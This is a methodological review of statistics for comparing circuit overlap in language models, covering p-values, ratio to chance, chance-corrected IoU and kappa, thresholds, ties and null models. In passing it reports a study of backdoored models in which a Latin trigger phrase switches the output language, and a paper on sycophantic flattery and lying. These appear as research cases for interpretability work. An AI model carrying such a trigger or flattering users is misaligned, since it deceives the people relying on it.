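A p-value measures how unlikely an overlap at least as large as the observed one would be under the null model, not how much the circuits share. With thousands of candidate components, even a small overlap can have a tiny p-value.

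For example, suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Small each have 50 of the model's 32,491 edges. The expected overlap is 0.08 edges. If the circuits share just three edges, the p-value is about 0.00006, even though 94% of each circuit's edges are not in the other (own calculation). In the ten-component model, by contrast, the two circuits can share two-thirds of their members and still have a p-value of 0.18.

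*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares language models before and after instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests), reports some of the most extreme p-values. For sets of ten heads, the 95th percentile of the IoU under the uniform null was about 0.05, which corresponds to a single shared head (1/19). The observed overlaps had p-values of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for these sets and at most 3 × 10⁻⁹³ for sets of 50 edges. The p-values for edges are smaller partly because there are far more edges to choose from and each set is larger, so they do not mean that the edges overlap more than the heads. The paper also cautions that the test does not compare one family of models with another.

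The same test supports a claim about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave in a particular way. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose developers had trained them to switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. For each model, they used activation patching to find the ten heads that responded most to the phrase and the ten that mattered most when ordinary text was in French or German. The two sets shared three to six heads, which gives an IoU of 0.18 to 0.43.

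The expected IoU was below 0.01 in every model, and Lasnier and colleagues calculated a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for five shared heads. Even three shared heads would have a p-value below 0.001 (own calculation). They conclude that the trigger uses the model's existing language heads instead of building a separate circuit. They justify the uniform null by citing earlier work that found heads to be specialised nearly uniformly. However, in their own results, the trigger heads of the 8-billion-parameter model were mostly in the top third of the network, so the heads there had a better chance of entering both sets.

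### Ratio to chance

Many papers divide the observed overlap by the expected overlap. This ratio to chance is easy to read: 25 shared heads against an expected 2.11 is 11.8 times chance. But its largest possible value depends on the size of the model. Two identical circuits of *a* members share all *a*, while chance would produce *a*²/*N*, so the ratio cannot exceed

$$\frac{a}{a^2/N} = \frac{N}{a}$$

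If the circuits differ in size, the limit is *N* divided by the size of the larger one.

Comparing ratios of observed to chance overlap between models is misleading because the largest possible ratio varies. IOI and Colored Objects share almost nine-tenths of their heads in GPT-2 Medium but only half of their top ten in GPT-2 Large. Yet the number of shared heads is 11.8 times chance in Medium and 36 times chance in Large. The largest possible ratio was 13 in Medium and 72 in Large (own calculations).

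*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compares flattery and lying in models of very different sizes. In a model with *N* heads, the paper takes the top √*N* heads for each task, rounded up. The overlap expected by chance is then always about one head, so the ratio of observed to expected overlap nearly equals the number of shared heads.

| Model | Heads | Taken per task | Shared | Fraction shared | Ratio to chance | Largest possible ratio (own calculation) |
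|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 | 14 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16 (own calculation) | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56 | 71 |

Gemma has the highest shared fraction of heads and the lowest ratio. Phi-4 has a higher ratio than Gemma, although its shared fraction is less than half as large. The paper notes that the ratio is "mechanically inflated" in bigger models and reports the shared fraction beside it. For circuits of equal size, dividing the ratio by its largest possible value gives the shared fraction, which for Llama is 56.3/71.1 = 0.79.

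The shared fraction can be compared across models, but it includes the overlap expected by chance. That overlap is negligible when each task's circuit contains 72 of 5,120 heads, but not when circuits make up a large share of the model.

### Chance-corrected overlap

Chance-corrected overlap subtracts the expected overlap and rescales what is left, so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical circuits:

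$$\text{corrected IoU} = \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{observed}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{expected}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{expected}}}$$

A negative value means that the circuits overlap less than expected by chance. For IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, the observed IoU is 0.78 and the expected IoU 0.04, so the corrected value is 0.77. For the same two tasks, the corrected value is 0.33 in GPT-2 Large and just below 0 in GPT-2 XL. For Greater-Than and Colored Objects, it is only 0.10, even though the p-value is 0.002 and the ratio is 6 (own calculations).

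The same correction is much older in other fields. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how far two people who sort the same items into categories agree beyond what chance would produce. If their observed rate of agreement is $p_o$ and the rate expected by chance is $p_e$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To apply kappa to circuits, we treat each circuit as a rater that sorts all *N* components into "in" and "out". Working through the algebra gives

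$$\kappa = \frac{2(kN - ab)}{N(a+b) - 2ab}$$

This equals the chance-corrected Dice coefficient (own derivation). For IOI and Colored Objects it is 0.87, while the corrected IoU is 0.77, so chance-corrected values still need to be reported with the name of the coefficient they are based on.

Machine-learning researchers met the problem again in feature selection, which means choosing the input variables that a predictive model will use. A spam filter, for instance, might use the frequencies of a few telling words. If the choice changes whenever the training data change slightly, it is hard to trust, so researchers measure how far repeated selections overlap. In 2007, Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index for two selections of equal size. In the notation used here, it is

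$$\frac{k - a^2/N}{a - a^2/N} = \frac{kN - a^2}{a(N-a)}$$

For circuits of equal size, this index is identical to kappa. In Kuncheva's example, which uses the same numbers as the ten-component model, two selections of three features out of ten share two features and score 11/21, or 0.52. Kuncheva also compares several measures on random selections. The ordinary IoU rose steadily as the selections grew, while the corrected index stayed around zero.

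Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed five properties that a measure of feature-selection stability should have. One is correction for chance, which requires the measure's expected value under random selection to be the same constant however many features are selected. None of the 15 published measures they checked had all five properties. Kuncheva's index fails because it is defined only for selections of equal size. Circuits built to a faithfulness target usually differ in size, so the index cannot be used to compare them.

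The corrected IoU can be used for circuits of unequal size, but like the ordinary IoU, it then has a maximum below 1. For Greater-Than and Colored Objects, the maximum is 9/28, or 0.32, before correction and 0.31 after, so a corrected value of 0.10 is about a third of the maximum (own calculations).

Researchers can avoid the limit by correcting IoM in the same way, dividing *k* − *ab*/*N* by the smaller size minus *ab*/*N*. The result for this pair is 0.40.

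### When the ratio and the corrected value disagree

*Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) compares circuits made of individual parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The researchers trained masks on GPT-2 that kept 5% or 50% of the parameters while preserving the model's answers on a task. The tasks included matching determiners to nouns ("this cat", "these cats"), judging statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal", and answering questions about attitudes to risk.

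Ge and colleagues compared each 5% circuit with a random 5% mask as a baseline. The formula predicts that a random mask will contain 5% of any circuit, since each parameter has a one-in-twenty chance of entering the mask. The measured overlaps with random masks were within 0.03 percentage points of that prediction, but circuits for different tasks shared 13% to 18% of their parameters. They also compared three of the 50% circuits, which shared 58% to 61%.

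| Circuit size | Expected | Observed | Ratio to chance (own calculation) | Chance-corrected (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of parameters | 5% | 13–18% | 2.6–3.6 | 0.08–0.14 |
| 50% of parameters | 50% | 58–61% | 1.2 | 0.16–0.22 |

The small circuits overlap more when measured by the ratio of observed to expected overlap, but the large ones overlap more after correcting for chance. The ratio cannot exceed 20 for the 5% circuits or 2 for the 50% circuits, so the large circuits could never have scored well on it. The corrected value measures where the overlap falls between chance and identity, and all of these circuits are much closer to chance. Significance tests would not help to decide between the two sizes, because with millions of parameters in each mask, almost any visible departure from the expected overlap would have a negligible p-value.

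### Text, images and sound

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, tend to do better on a question about text than on the same question about a picture. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used chance-corrected IoU to test whether these models use the same circuit for both versions of a task.

The study tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five purpose-built tasks: counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given place in a scene, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. Each task has two versions. In the counting task, for example, the model must say how many bananas there are in either a list of words or a picture of the same objects.

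A component was an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position in the prompt. For each version of each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that kept more than 80% of the model's performance. They then divided each circuit into the parts that act on the data (the list or picture), on the question, and at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The models have far more neurons than heads, so the researchers calculated the IoU separately for each and averaged the two to keep the neurons from determining almost the entire result. Words and image patches have no natural one-to-one match, so for the data they compared heads and neurons regardless of position.

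To estimate the overlap expected by chance, Nikankin and colleagues generated random circuits with the same numbers of components as the real ones. Corrected for chance, the overlap averaged 12% at the question and 38% at the answer, and was close to zero on the data. They conclude that the text and image versions use "relatively disjoint" circuits, but when they swapped parts of the circuits in a separate test, they found that parts with little overlap can do the same job.

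The low overlap at the question is striking because its wording was the same in both versions. The 38% at the answer is harder to interpret because the circuits differed in size. Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average, and image circuits 15%. Two random circuits of those sizes have an expected IoU of 0.05, so chance would produce little overlap. But even if the image circuit contained the whole text circuit, the IoU would be only 0.47 and the corrected IoU 0.44 (own calculations). If the same size imbalance held at the answer position, 38% would be close to the maximum.

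The imbalance is probably smaller at the answer position. The researchers attribute the larger image circuits to the many tokens that an image takes up, and both versions have a single token there. Without the size of each part, we cannot tell how close the 38% is to its limit.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, applied the same correction to written and spoken versions of sentences in two audio models. Their circuits contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox, which gives expected IoUs of 0.11 and 0.05 (own calculation). Corrected overlap was between 0.54 and 0.68 at the question and between 0.66 and 0.89 at the answer. On the data, the overlap was about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio but above 0.40 in Ultravox. Circuit size cannot explain that difference, because Qwen2-Audio had the larger circuits and chance alone would have produced more overlap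 there.

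## Circuit size and discovery thresholds

The overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size, which researchers usually set indirectly, through the discovery threshold. Moving the threshold changes both the observed overlap and the chance level, often by different amounts.

### Three threshold rules

The simplest way to set a circuit's size is to keep a fixed number or share of the highest-scoring components. Lasnier and colleagues kept the top ten heads, and Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% or 5% of edges. All circuits in a comparison are then the same size, so researchers can calculate the overlap expected by chance before running the experiment.

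The drawback is that some tasks need far fewer edges than others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how much of a model's judgement the researchers recovered by restoring its top-ranked edges. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the judgement. For Gemma-3-27B, on a task about the quality of AI-written answers, five edges were enough. A top-200 circuit for that task would contain 195 edges that add almost nothing but still count towards its overlap with other circuits.

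Researchers can instead keep every node or edge whose score exceeds a fixed cut-off. Circuit size can then vary, and it depends partly on the units of the scores. If one task's scores are ten times as large as another's because the researcher measured logits instead of probabilities, the same cut-off will keep many more edges for the first task.

Circuit size can also be sensitive to the cut-off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chose one cut-off per model by balancing circuit size against how closely the circuit's predictions matched the full model's. Using the next higher or lower cut-off changed the number of edges by a factor of two to three. For small circuits, that changes the expected IoU by about the same factor (own calculation).

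The third rule keeps the smallest circuit that reaches a target performance, such as a faithfulness of 0.85. Circuit size can again vary between tasks, and a task that relies on many weak edges gets a large circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that fewer edges carry a given behaviour. It applied this rule to the original models, keeping the smallest circuit whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the full model's, and then measured how much of the condensed circuit was already in the original one.

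The recall expected by chance equals the original circuit's share of all edges. Over 32 comparisons, the median recall was 100%, compared with 8% expected by chance. Recall was only 57% and 39% in two comparisons, but the original circuit was the smaller one in both, with 343 edges against 595 and 798 against 1,976. Recall therefore could not have exceeded 58% and 40%, respectively (own calculation).

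A stricter target makes circuits larger, which raises the overlap expected by chance. In one analysis, Sheng and Fu looked for the smallest circuit whose loss stayed within a set budget. When they tightened the budget from 0.20 to 0.04, the average circuit grew from 24% to 36% of the available components. For two random circuits of the average size, this would raise the expected IoU from 0.13 to 0.22 (own calculation). A strict target may also be impossible to meet. Only 30% of the circuits met the 0.04 budget, compared with 76% for 0.20.

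A finding is more convincing if it holds under different rules for choosing circuit size. In Qwen3-8B, Kisako and colleagues found largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language tasks with both of their fixed sizes and with their faithfulness target. A narrower result, in Llama-3.1-8B, did depend on the rule. With a fixed size of 2.5%, the circuit for writing out a sum in words could also do arithmetic reasonably well, but this transfer was weaker with the faithfulness target. They suggest that the fixed size had added edges that writing out the sum doesn't need.

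### Expected overlap at different sizes

When two circuits each contain a share *q* of the components, the formula for expected IoU reduces to *q*/(2 − *q*). The last column of this table gives the chance-corrected value of an observed IoU of 0.40 at each circuit size (own calculations).

| Share of components in each circuit | Expected IoU | Corrected value of an observed IoU of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
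| 1% | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.10 |

An IoU of 0.40 is strong evidence against random selection when circuits contain 1% of the components, but it is only slightly above chance when they contain half. Edge circuits usually fall near the top of the table and component circuits further down, because a model has far fewer components than edges.

An invented case shows how the threshold can determine the result. Suppose a model has 400 components, and a researcher ranks them by importance for two tasks. The same five components come top in both rankings, and the other 395 are in unrelated orders. If each circuit consists of the top *k* components, the circuits share those five plus whatever chance adds from the rest:

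$$E[\text{shared}] = 5 + \frac{(k-5)^2}{395}$$

| *k* | Expected shared | IoU | Chance IoU | Corrected IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.013 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 27.8 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 101.3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

As circuit size increases, the IoU falls from 1 to about 0.11 and then rises again. It is 0.34 for both the top ten components and the top 200, but nearly all the overlap in the top ten comes from the five components that the tasks really share, while nearly all the overlap in the top 200 is due to chance.

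Correcting for chance removes the misleading rise at large *k*, but the corrected value still falls from 1.00 to 0.01 even though the tasks share the same five components throughout. Because no single threshold is right, researchers should plot overlap against the threshold, with the chance curve beside it. Here the two curves would be far apart at *k* = 5 and nearly equal by *k* = 100, showing that the tasks share more than chance predicts only among their top-ranked components.

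Some studies come close to this. Li and Subramani repeated their comparisons with circuits of 1% to 30% of the model. Lasnier and colleagues plotted the overlap expected by chance, but against the number of heads in the model rather than the circuit size, which they fixed at ten.

### Selection thresholds in Gemma-9B

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, reported that the pattern of sharing between tasks changes with the threshold. They studied Gemma-9B, a language model with hundreds of attention heads, on three tasks that require telling correct examples from incorrect ones. The grammar task contrasts phrases such as "that actress" and "that actresses", the arithmetic task uses equations with right and wrong answers, and the third task uses short word problems.

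They first ablated the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time and kept the most sensitive quarter of the layers. They then discarded random groups of heads from those layers, aiming for a small set in which any ten heads would restore at least a quarter of the lost performance. To measure performance, they trained a simple classifier on the model's final-layer representation to separate correct from incorrect examples. Because the search is random, they ran it 20 times for each task and recorded how often it selected each head.

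Chowdhary and colleagues compared the tasks at selection thresholds of 50%, 75% and 95%. Higher thresholds keep fewer heads, favouring those selected most often. At 50%, grammar and arithmetic had an IoU of about 0.20. At 75%, this fell to about 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 for arithmetic and word problems. At 95%, no two tasks overlapped much. They conclude that grammar and arithmetic share many weak heads, that arithmetic and word problems share more of the strong ones, and that each task has its own "super-heads".

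The evidence for the reversal at 75% is weak. The two IoUs differ by about one percentage point, which would be a difference of about one head if each pair of circuits had around 100 distinct heads. The paper doesn't give the circuit sizes or chance levels at each threshold. Some of the fall from 0.20 to 0.09 would occur anyway as the circuits shrink.

The observed IoU of 0.20 may not be above chance, depending on how many heads the 50% threshold kept. The paper describes its thresholds as percentages of the most frequently selected heads. If the 50% threshold kept half of all the heads in the model, two unrelated circuits would have an expected IoU of 0.33. If it kept half of a much smaller group, 0.20 could be far above chance.

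Selection frequency is also a coarse score. Over 20 runs, it can take only 21 values (0 to 20), so among hundreds of heads, many must tie. A threshold that keeps a fixed number of heads may therefore have to keep some tied heads and drop others.

### Breaking ties

When heads have tied scores, the tie-breaking rule can change the measured overlap. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for the highest score on each of two tasks, and the researcher wants the top ten for each. Software that takes tied heads in numerical order will choose the same ten both times, for an IoU of 1. Choosing ten of them at random for each task would give one shared head on average, an IoU of about 0.05.

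Sheng and Fu got a similar result when they scored the heads of their proof-predicting transformer by counting connections. The table gives their full results for the dense version, in which any weight can be non-zero, and the version in which 75% of the weights are zero.

| Examples | Heads, ties in numerical order | Heads, ties at random | Groups of connections | Score-weighted baseline for groups |
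|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions correct | 0.666 | 0.028 | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Near misses | 0.554 | 0.027 | 0.142 | 0.137 |

Two sets of ten heads with an IoU of 0.666 share eight heads, while an IoU of 0.028 corresponds to an average of about half a shared head (own calculation). Both columns use the same extracted circuits and scores.

A standard significance test would not have revealed the problem. Sheng and Fu compared the IoU of 0.666 with that of random sets of heads and found a p-value below 0.001. The result was unlikely under random selection, but the heads' numbering caused it. They also drew their random sets only from the 31 heads that appeared in at least one top ten, which gave an expected IoU of 0.199. Drawing from all 1,024 heads would have given 0.005.

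They checked the result using the method adapted from EAP-IG, whose scores had no ties at the cut-off, and found head overlap at chance level. They also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time and ranked them by the effect on the model's loss. The sets of ten highest-ranked heads in the two versions had an average IoU of 0.006, again about what chance would produce.

The overlap between groups of connections, which the paper calls structural overlap, does not depend on how the heads are numbered. Each group contains the connections in one layer that join the same types of component and have the same relation to the circuits for simpler proofs. The observed overlap of 0.163 is above the 0.126 expected if every group is equally likely to be chosen (p = 0.04), but close to the 0.155 expected if groups with higher scores are more likely to be chosen (p = 0.32). The evidence for shared structure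 therefore depends on which of these null models is more realistic.

The 75% version was also an unusually weak case. Structural overlap with the dense version was 0.287 for the version with 25% of its weights at zero, against a score-weighted baseline of 0.215. It was 0.326 against 0.186 for the 50% version, and 0.167 against 0.109 for the 90% version. So the dense version may well share some structure with the sparse ones, even though the main comparison didn't detect it.

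A small pool of candidates can inflate overlap. Sheng and Fu compared dense and sparse models with eight layers and with four, before the reinforcement learning that the main models went through. Structural overlap was about 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four, but the random baselines were about 0.15 and 0.39, so neither pair was clearly above chance.

#### Head numbers in separately trained models

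All of these comparisons are between models, not tasks. When two models are trained separately, there is no particular reason for the same function to end up in the head with the same number, a problem that does not arise within a single model. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping head 3 and head 7, along with all their weights, would not change the model's behavior.

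The dense and sparse versions used the same random seed in training, so their heads might partly correspond if they started from the same weights. But the sparse version had to learn with most of its weights at zero, and the paper does not establish that its heads still match those of the dense version. Near-zero overlap could mean that the two versions use different mechanisms, or that they use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads. To tell which, researchers would have to match heads by function before counting how many are shared.

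The same problem casts doubt on the paper's comparisons across random seeds, which broke ties in numerical order. Average head overlap between models trained from different seeds was 0.56 for dense models and 0.95 for models with 90% of their weights at zero. Head numbers should correspond least across seeds, so overlap this high is probably an artifact of the tie-breaking rule.

When researchers compare two tasks in the same model, head 3 is the same head for both, so ties are the only remaining problem. Ties are most serious when scores are counts, such as the number of connections or the number of runs that selected a head. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state the tie-breaking rule along with the threshold and the random baseline. Breaking ties at random many times and reporting the average would remove the effect of how the heads are numbered.

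### Pooling circuits of different sizes

When the threshold doesn't fix circuit size, a study can average over circuits of very different sizes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale varied the edge-scoring method, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the performance metric, the threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts, using only options from published work.

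Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges. Pairs of circuits had a median IoU of 0.04 and a mean of 0.14. Two random circuits of the median size, 200 edges, have an expected IoU of 0.0031, so Mahale describes the mean overlap as about 45 times chance. The paper also calls the circuits "almost disjoint".

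The mix of circuit sizes strongly affects both descriptions. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can have an IoU of at most 0.001. In 52% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 20 times as large as the other, which limits their IoU to 0.05. The median therefore could not have exceeded 0.05, and the observed median was 0.04. Even if every smaller circuit had been contained in every larger one, the mean would have been 0.29 (own calculations from the published sizes).

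The ratio of 45 is too high because it divides the mean overlap across all circuit sizes by the chance level at one size. Large circuits overlap much more by chance. For example, two random circuits of 10,000 edges have an expected IoU of 0.18. Averaging the chance level over the actual mix of sizes gives about 0.023, so the mean overlap is about six times chance (own calculation).

In Mahale's analysis, the threshold explained only 4% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts explained 79%. Two studies that require the same faithfulness can therefore produce circuits of very different sizes if they ablate differently.

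#### A reversed comparison with chance

Mahale's main results measure how often a claim based on a circuit changes when the analyst changes the settings, not how much circuits overlap. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Each statement described the circuit as mostly in early, middle or late layers and as sparse, moderate or distributed. The rate of change is the share of pairs of settings that led to different statements, so a lower rate means more stable claims.

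| Circuits compared | Rate of change, discovered circuits | Rate of change, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes pooled | 0.732 | 0.677 |
| Same size only | 0.275 | 0.423 |
| 10 edges | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 1,000 edges | 0.513 | 0 |
| 10,000 edges | 0 | 0 |

Claims based on discovered circuits changed more often than claims based on random circuits of matching sizes when Mahale pooled all sizes, but less often when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size.

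The reversal occurs because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's components. Such circuits make up 45% of the pool and all lead to the same statement, so random circuits look stable for a reason unrelated to finding a mechanism.

The average at fixed size also combines opposite results. Just over half the same-size pairs were pairs of 10-edge circuits (own calculation), and at that size discovered circuits did much better than random ones. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits gave less stable claims than random ones. A table of results at each size is therefore more informative than either average.

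Pooling task pairs with different circuit sizes can also reverse a comparison of overlaps. Suppose a model has 400 components. Two related tasks have circuits of 20 components each and share six, while two unrelated tasks have circuits of 200 each and share 100. The related pair has an IoU of 0.18 and the unrelated pair 0.33, but chance would produce about 0.03 and 0.33, so only the related pair overlaps more than chance. Averaging raw IoU across pairs like these could make unrelated tasks appear to share more than related ones.

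### Measures that need no threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a circuit size by comparing the two rankings directly. The main measures differ in how much weight they give to the top of the rankings.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced rank-biased overlap in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010), to compare lists such as the results of two search engines. At each depth *d*, it takes the top *d* items of both lists and calculates the fraction they share. It then averages these fractions, giving less weight to each greater depth:

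$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top *d* items of the two lists, and *p*, called the persistence, is the chance, between 0 and 1, that someone reading down the lists continues to the next item. The first ten ranks carry 86% of the weight at a persistence of 0.9, and the first 50 carry about the same share at 0.98. Rank-biased overlap therefore replaces a sharp threshold with a gradual one, but the researcher still has to choose *p*, which determines how the weight is spread across ranks.

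Spearman's correlation, which Charles Spearman proposed in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904), uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of component *i*, and there are *n* components without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A move from rank 1 to 11 counts the same as a move from rank 301 to 311. This is a weakness for comparing circuits, because most components have little effect on any one task and their order is largely noise.

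In the invented case with 400 components, the two measures give very different results. The values in the table (own calculations) assume that the five shared components are in the same order in both rankings.

| Measure | Expected value | Level for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap, persistence 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap, persistence 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.04 | 0 |

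With 400 components, a correlation of 0.04 would be indistinguishable from zero, so Spearman's measure would not detect the sharing. It is better suited to testing whether two sets of scores agree in general. Li and Subramani used it to compare EAP-IG with another scoring method, relevance patching, on the same examples. The average correlation was 0.36, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23.

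Rank–rank hypergeometric overlap uses every threshold instead of weighting them. *Rank–Rank Hypergeometric Overlap* (Plaisier, Taschereau and colleagues, 2010) introduced the method to compare experiments that rank thousands of genes by how much their activity changes. For every pair of thresholds *i* and *j*, it counts the items shared by the top *i* of one list and the top *j* of the other and calculates the hypergeometric p-value. A heat map of these p-values shows where in the two rankings the overlap is most surprising. Because *i* and *j* can differ, the map can also show that a small circuit for one task lies inside a larger circuit for another.

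In the invented case, the p-value would be about 1 × 10⁻¹¹ for the top five of both lists, 0.002 for the top 20 if they shared only those same five components, and about 0.46 for the top 200, with 101 shared (own calculations). The map would therefore highlight the five shared components without anyone choosing *k* = 5 in advance. But it weights thresholds by statistical significance, not by the amount of overlap. It also involves many tests at once, so researchers must allow for the possibility that one appears significant by chance.

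Sheng and Fu found a case where comparing ranks was more informative than comparing top tens. They extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model and compared the groups of connections. The top tens had an IoU of about 0.8, but random choices from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77, so the overlap was little evidence that the extraction was repeatable. Chance overlap would be that high if there were only about a dozen candidates for the ten places (own calculation). Rank-biased overlap was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings, so the two extractions had put the candidates in a similar order.

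These measures don't apply to methods that produce a circuit without ranking its members, such as some trained masks. Rankings also need a rule for ties. Spearman's measure usually gives tied items their average rank, but software that sorts tied heads in numerical order can inflate rank-biased overlap, just as it inflates IoU.

The chance levels in this section mostly come from the uniform null. If a few heads or MLP blocks score highly on almost every task, the gap between an overlap curve and its uniform chance curve will be widest where those components enter the circuits.

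## Null models for components of unequal importance

The uniform null predicts too little overlap when some components, such as mover heads, are useful for many tasks. Researchers can calculate this error and reduce it with other null models.

### How unequal inclusion raises expected overlap

The inclusion probability of a component is the chance that it enters a task's circuit under a null model. Call this probability $p_i$ for the first task and $q_i$ for the second. If the tasks have no special connection, component *i* enters the two circuits independently and so enters both with probability $p_i q_i$. Adding up over all *N* components gives the expected number shared:

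$$E[k] = \sum_i p_i q_i = N\left(\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \text{cov}(p,q)\right)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the average inclusion probabilities. The covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is the average of $(p_i - \bar{p})(q_i - \bar{q})$ and is positive when the components likely to enter one circuit are also likely to enter the other. The first term equals the uniform null's prediction, *ab*/*N*, because $N\bar{p}$ and $N\bar{q}$ are the average circuit sizes, *a* and *b*. The uniform null sets the covariance to zero.

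Consider an invented model with 384 heads, as many as GPT-2 Medium. Twenty of them enter any task's circuit with probability 0.8, and the average circuit has 28 heads. The 20 common heads fill 16 of those places on average. The other 364 heads fill the remaining 12, so each has an inclusion probability of 12/364, or 0.033. The expected number of shared heads is

$$20 \times 0.8^2 + 364 \times 0.033^2 = 12.8 + 0.4 = 13.2$$

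The uniform null predicts 28 × 28/384, or 2.0, shared heads. The other 11 come from the covariance, although nothing links the two tasks. Testing 13 shared heads against the uniform null would give a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ (own calculation).

The size of the error depends on how unequal the inclusion probabilities are. In the table, the average circuit always has 28 heads, and only the probability for the 20 common heads changes (own calculations).

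| Inclusion probability of the 20 common heads | Expected shared heads | Approximate expected IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.073 (same as all others) | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 13.2 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 20.2 | 0.56 |

Importance scores often have a heavy tail, with a few components scoring far higher than the rest. If the same few score far higher on most tasks, the model is near the bottom of this table. The covariance can also be negative, for example when one task relies on early layers and another on late ones. The uniform null then predicts too *much* overlap, and a real connection between the tasks will look weaker than it is.

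Even a core of common heads would not easily explain the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects. If 20 heads each had a 0.8 probability of being in a circuit, the probability of two circuits sharing 25 or more heads would be only about 10⁻⁸ (own calculation). A core of about 26 heads shared by almost every circuit would produce this overlap, but the World Capitals circuit in the same model has only seven heads, too few to contain such a core.

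### Shuffling within layers and component types

The simplest correction is a stratified null, which randomises only within groups of similar components. It keeps the number of members that each circuit takes from each group and randomises which members those are. If group *g* has $N_g$ components, of which the circuits take $a_g$ and $b_g$, then

$$E[k] = \sum_g \frac{a_g b_g}{N_g}$$

When the groups are layers, researchers usually run this as a permutation test. They shuffle the heads' labels within each layer, count the overlap, and repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much overlap as the real circuits.

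Suppose a model has 24 layers of 16 heads, and two circuits each include four heads from each of the same seven layers. The uniform null predicts about two shared heads, but the stratified null predicts seven (7 × 4 × 4/16). An overlap of seven would therefore show only that both tasks use the same layers.

The weakness of this method is that it treats all the heads in a layer as interchangeable. In the covariance formula, it allows for differences between layers but sets the covariance within each layer to zero. If the 20 common heads in the invented model were in 20 different layers, the stratified null would predict 2.2 shared heads, hardly more than the uniform null. If they were in two layers, ten in each, it would predict 8.8. The correct figure is 13.2 in both cases (own calculations).

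*Rewired or Gated?* controlled for depth in its ablation test but not in its overlap test, which used the uniform null. To check that its selected heads had a special effect on the model's behaviour, it ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same upper half of the network. Restricting the overlap test to that half would at most double the expected number of shared heads, which is too little to matter for p-values below 10⁻¹⁴.

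The same formula works for component types, and the correction can be large for circuits that mix attention heads with MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up the vast majority of the components shared across tasks, in every model and task they tried. Attention heads appeared mainly in the unshared parts of larger circuits.

Suppose that two circuits in GPT-2 Small each contain ten of its 144 heads and ten of its 12 MLP blocks. The uniform null predicts 20 × 20/156, or 2.6, shared components. Treating heads and MLP blocks separately raises the prediction to 9.0, of which 8.3 are MLP blocks. The circuits must share at least eight MLP blocks, because each omits only two of the 12 (own calculations).

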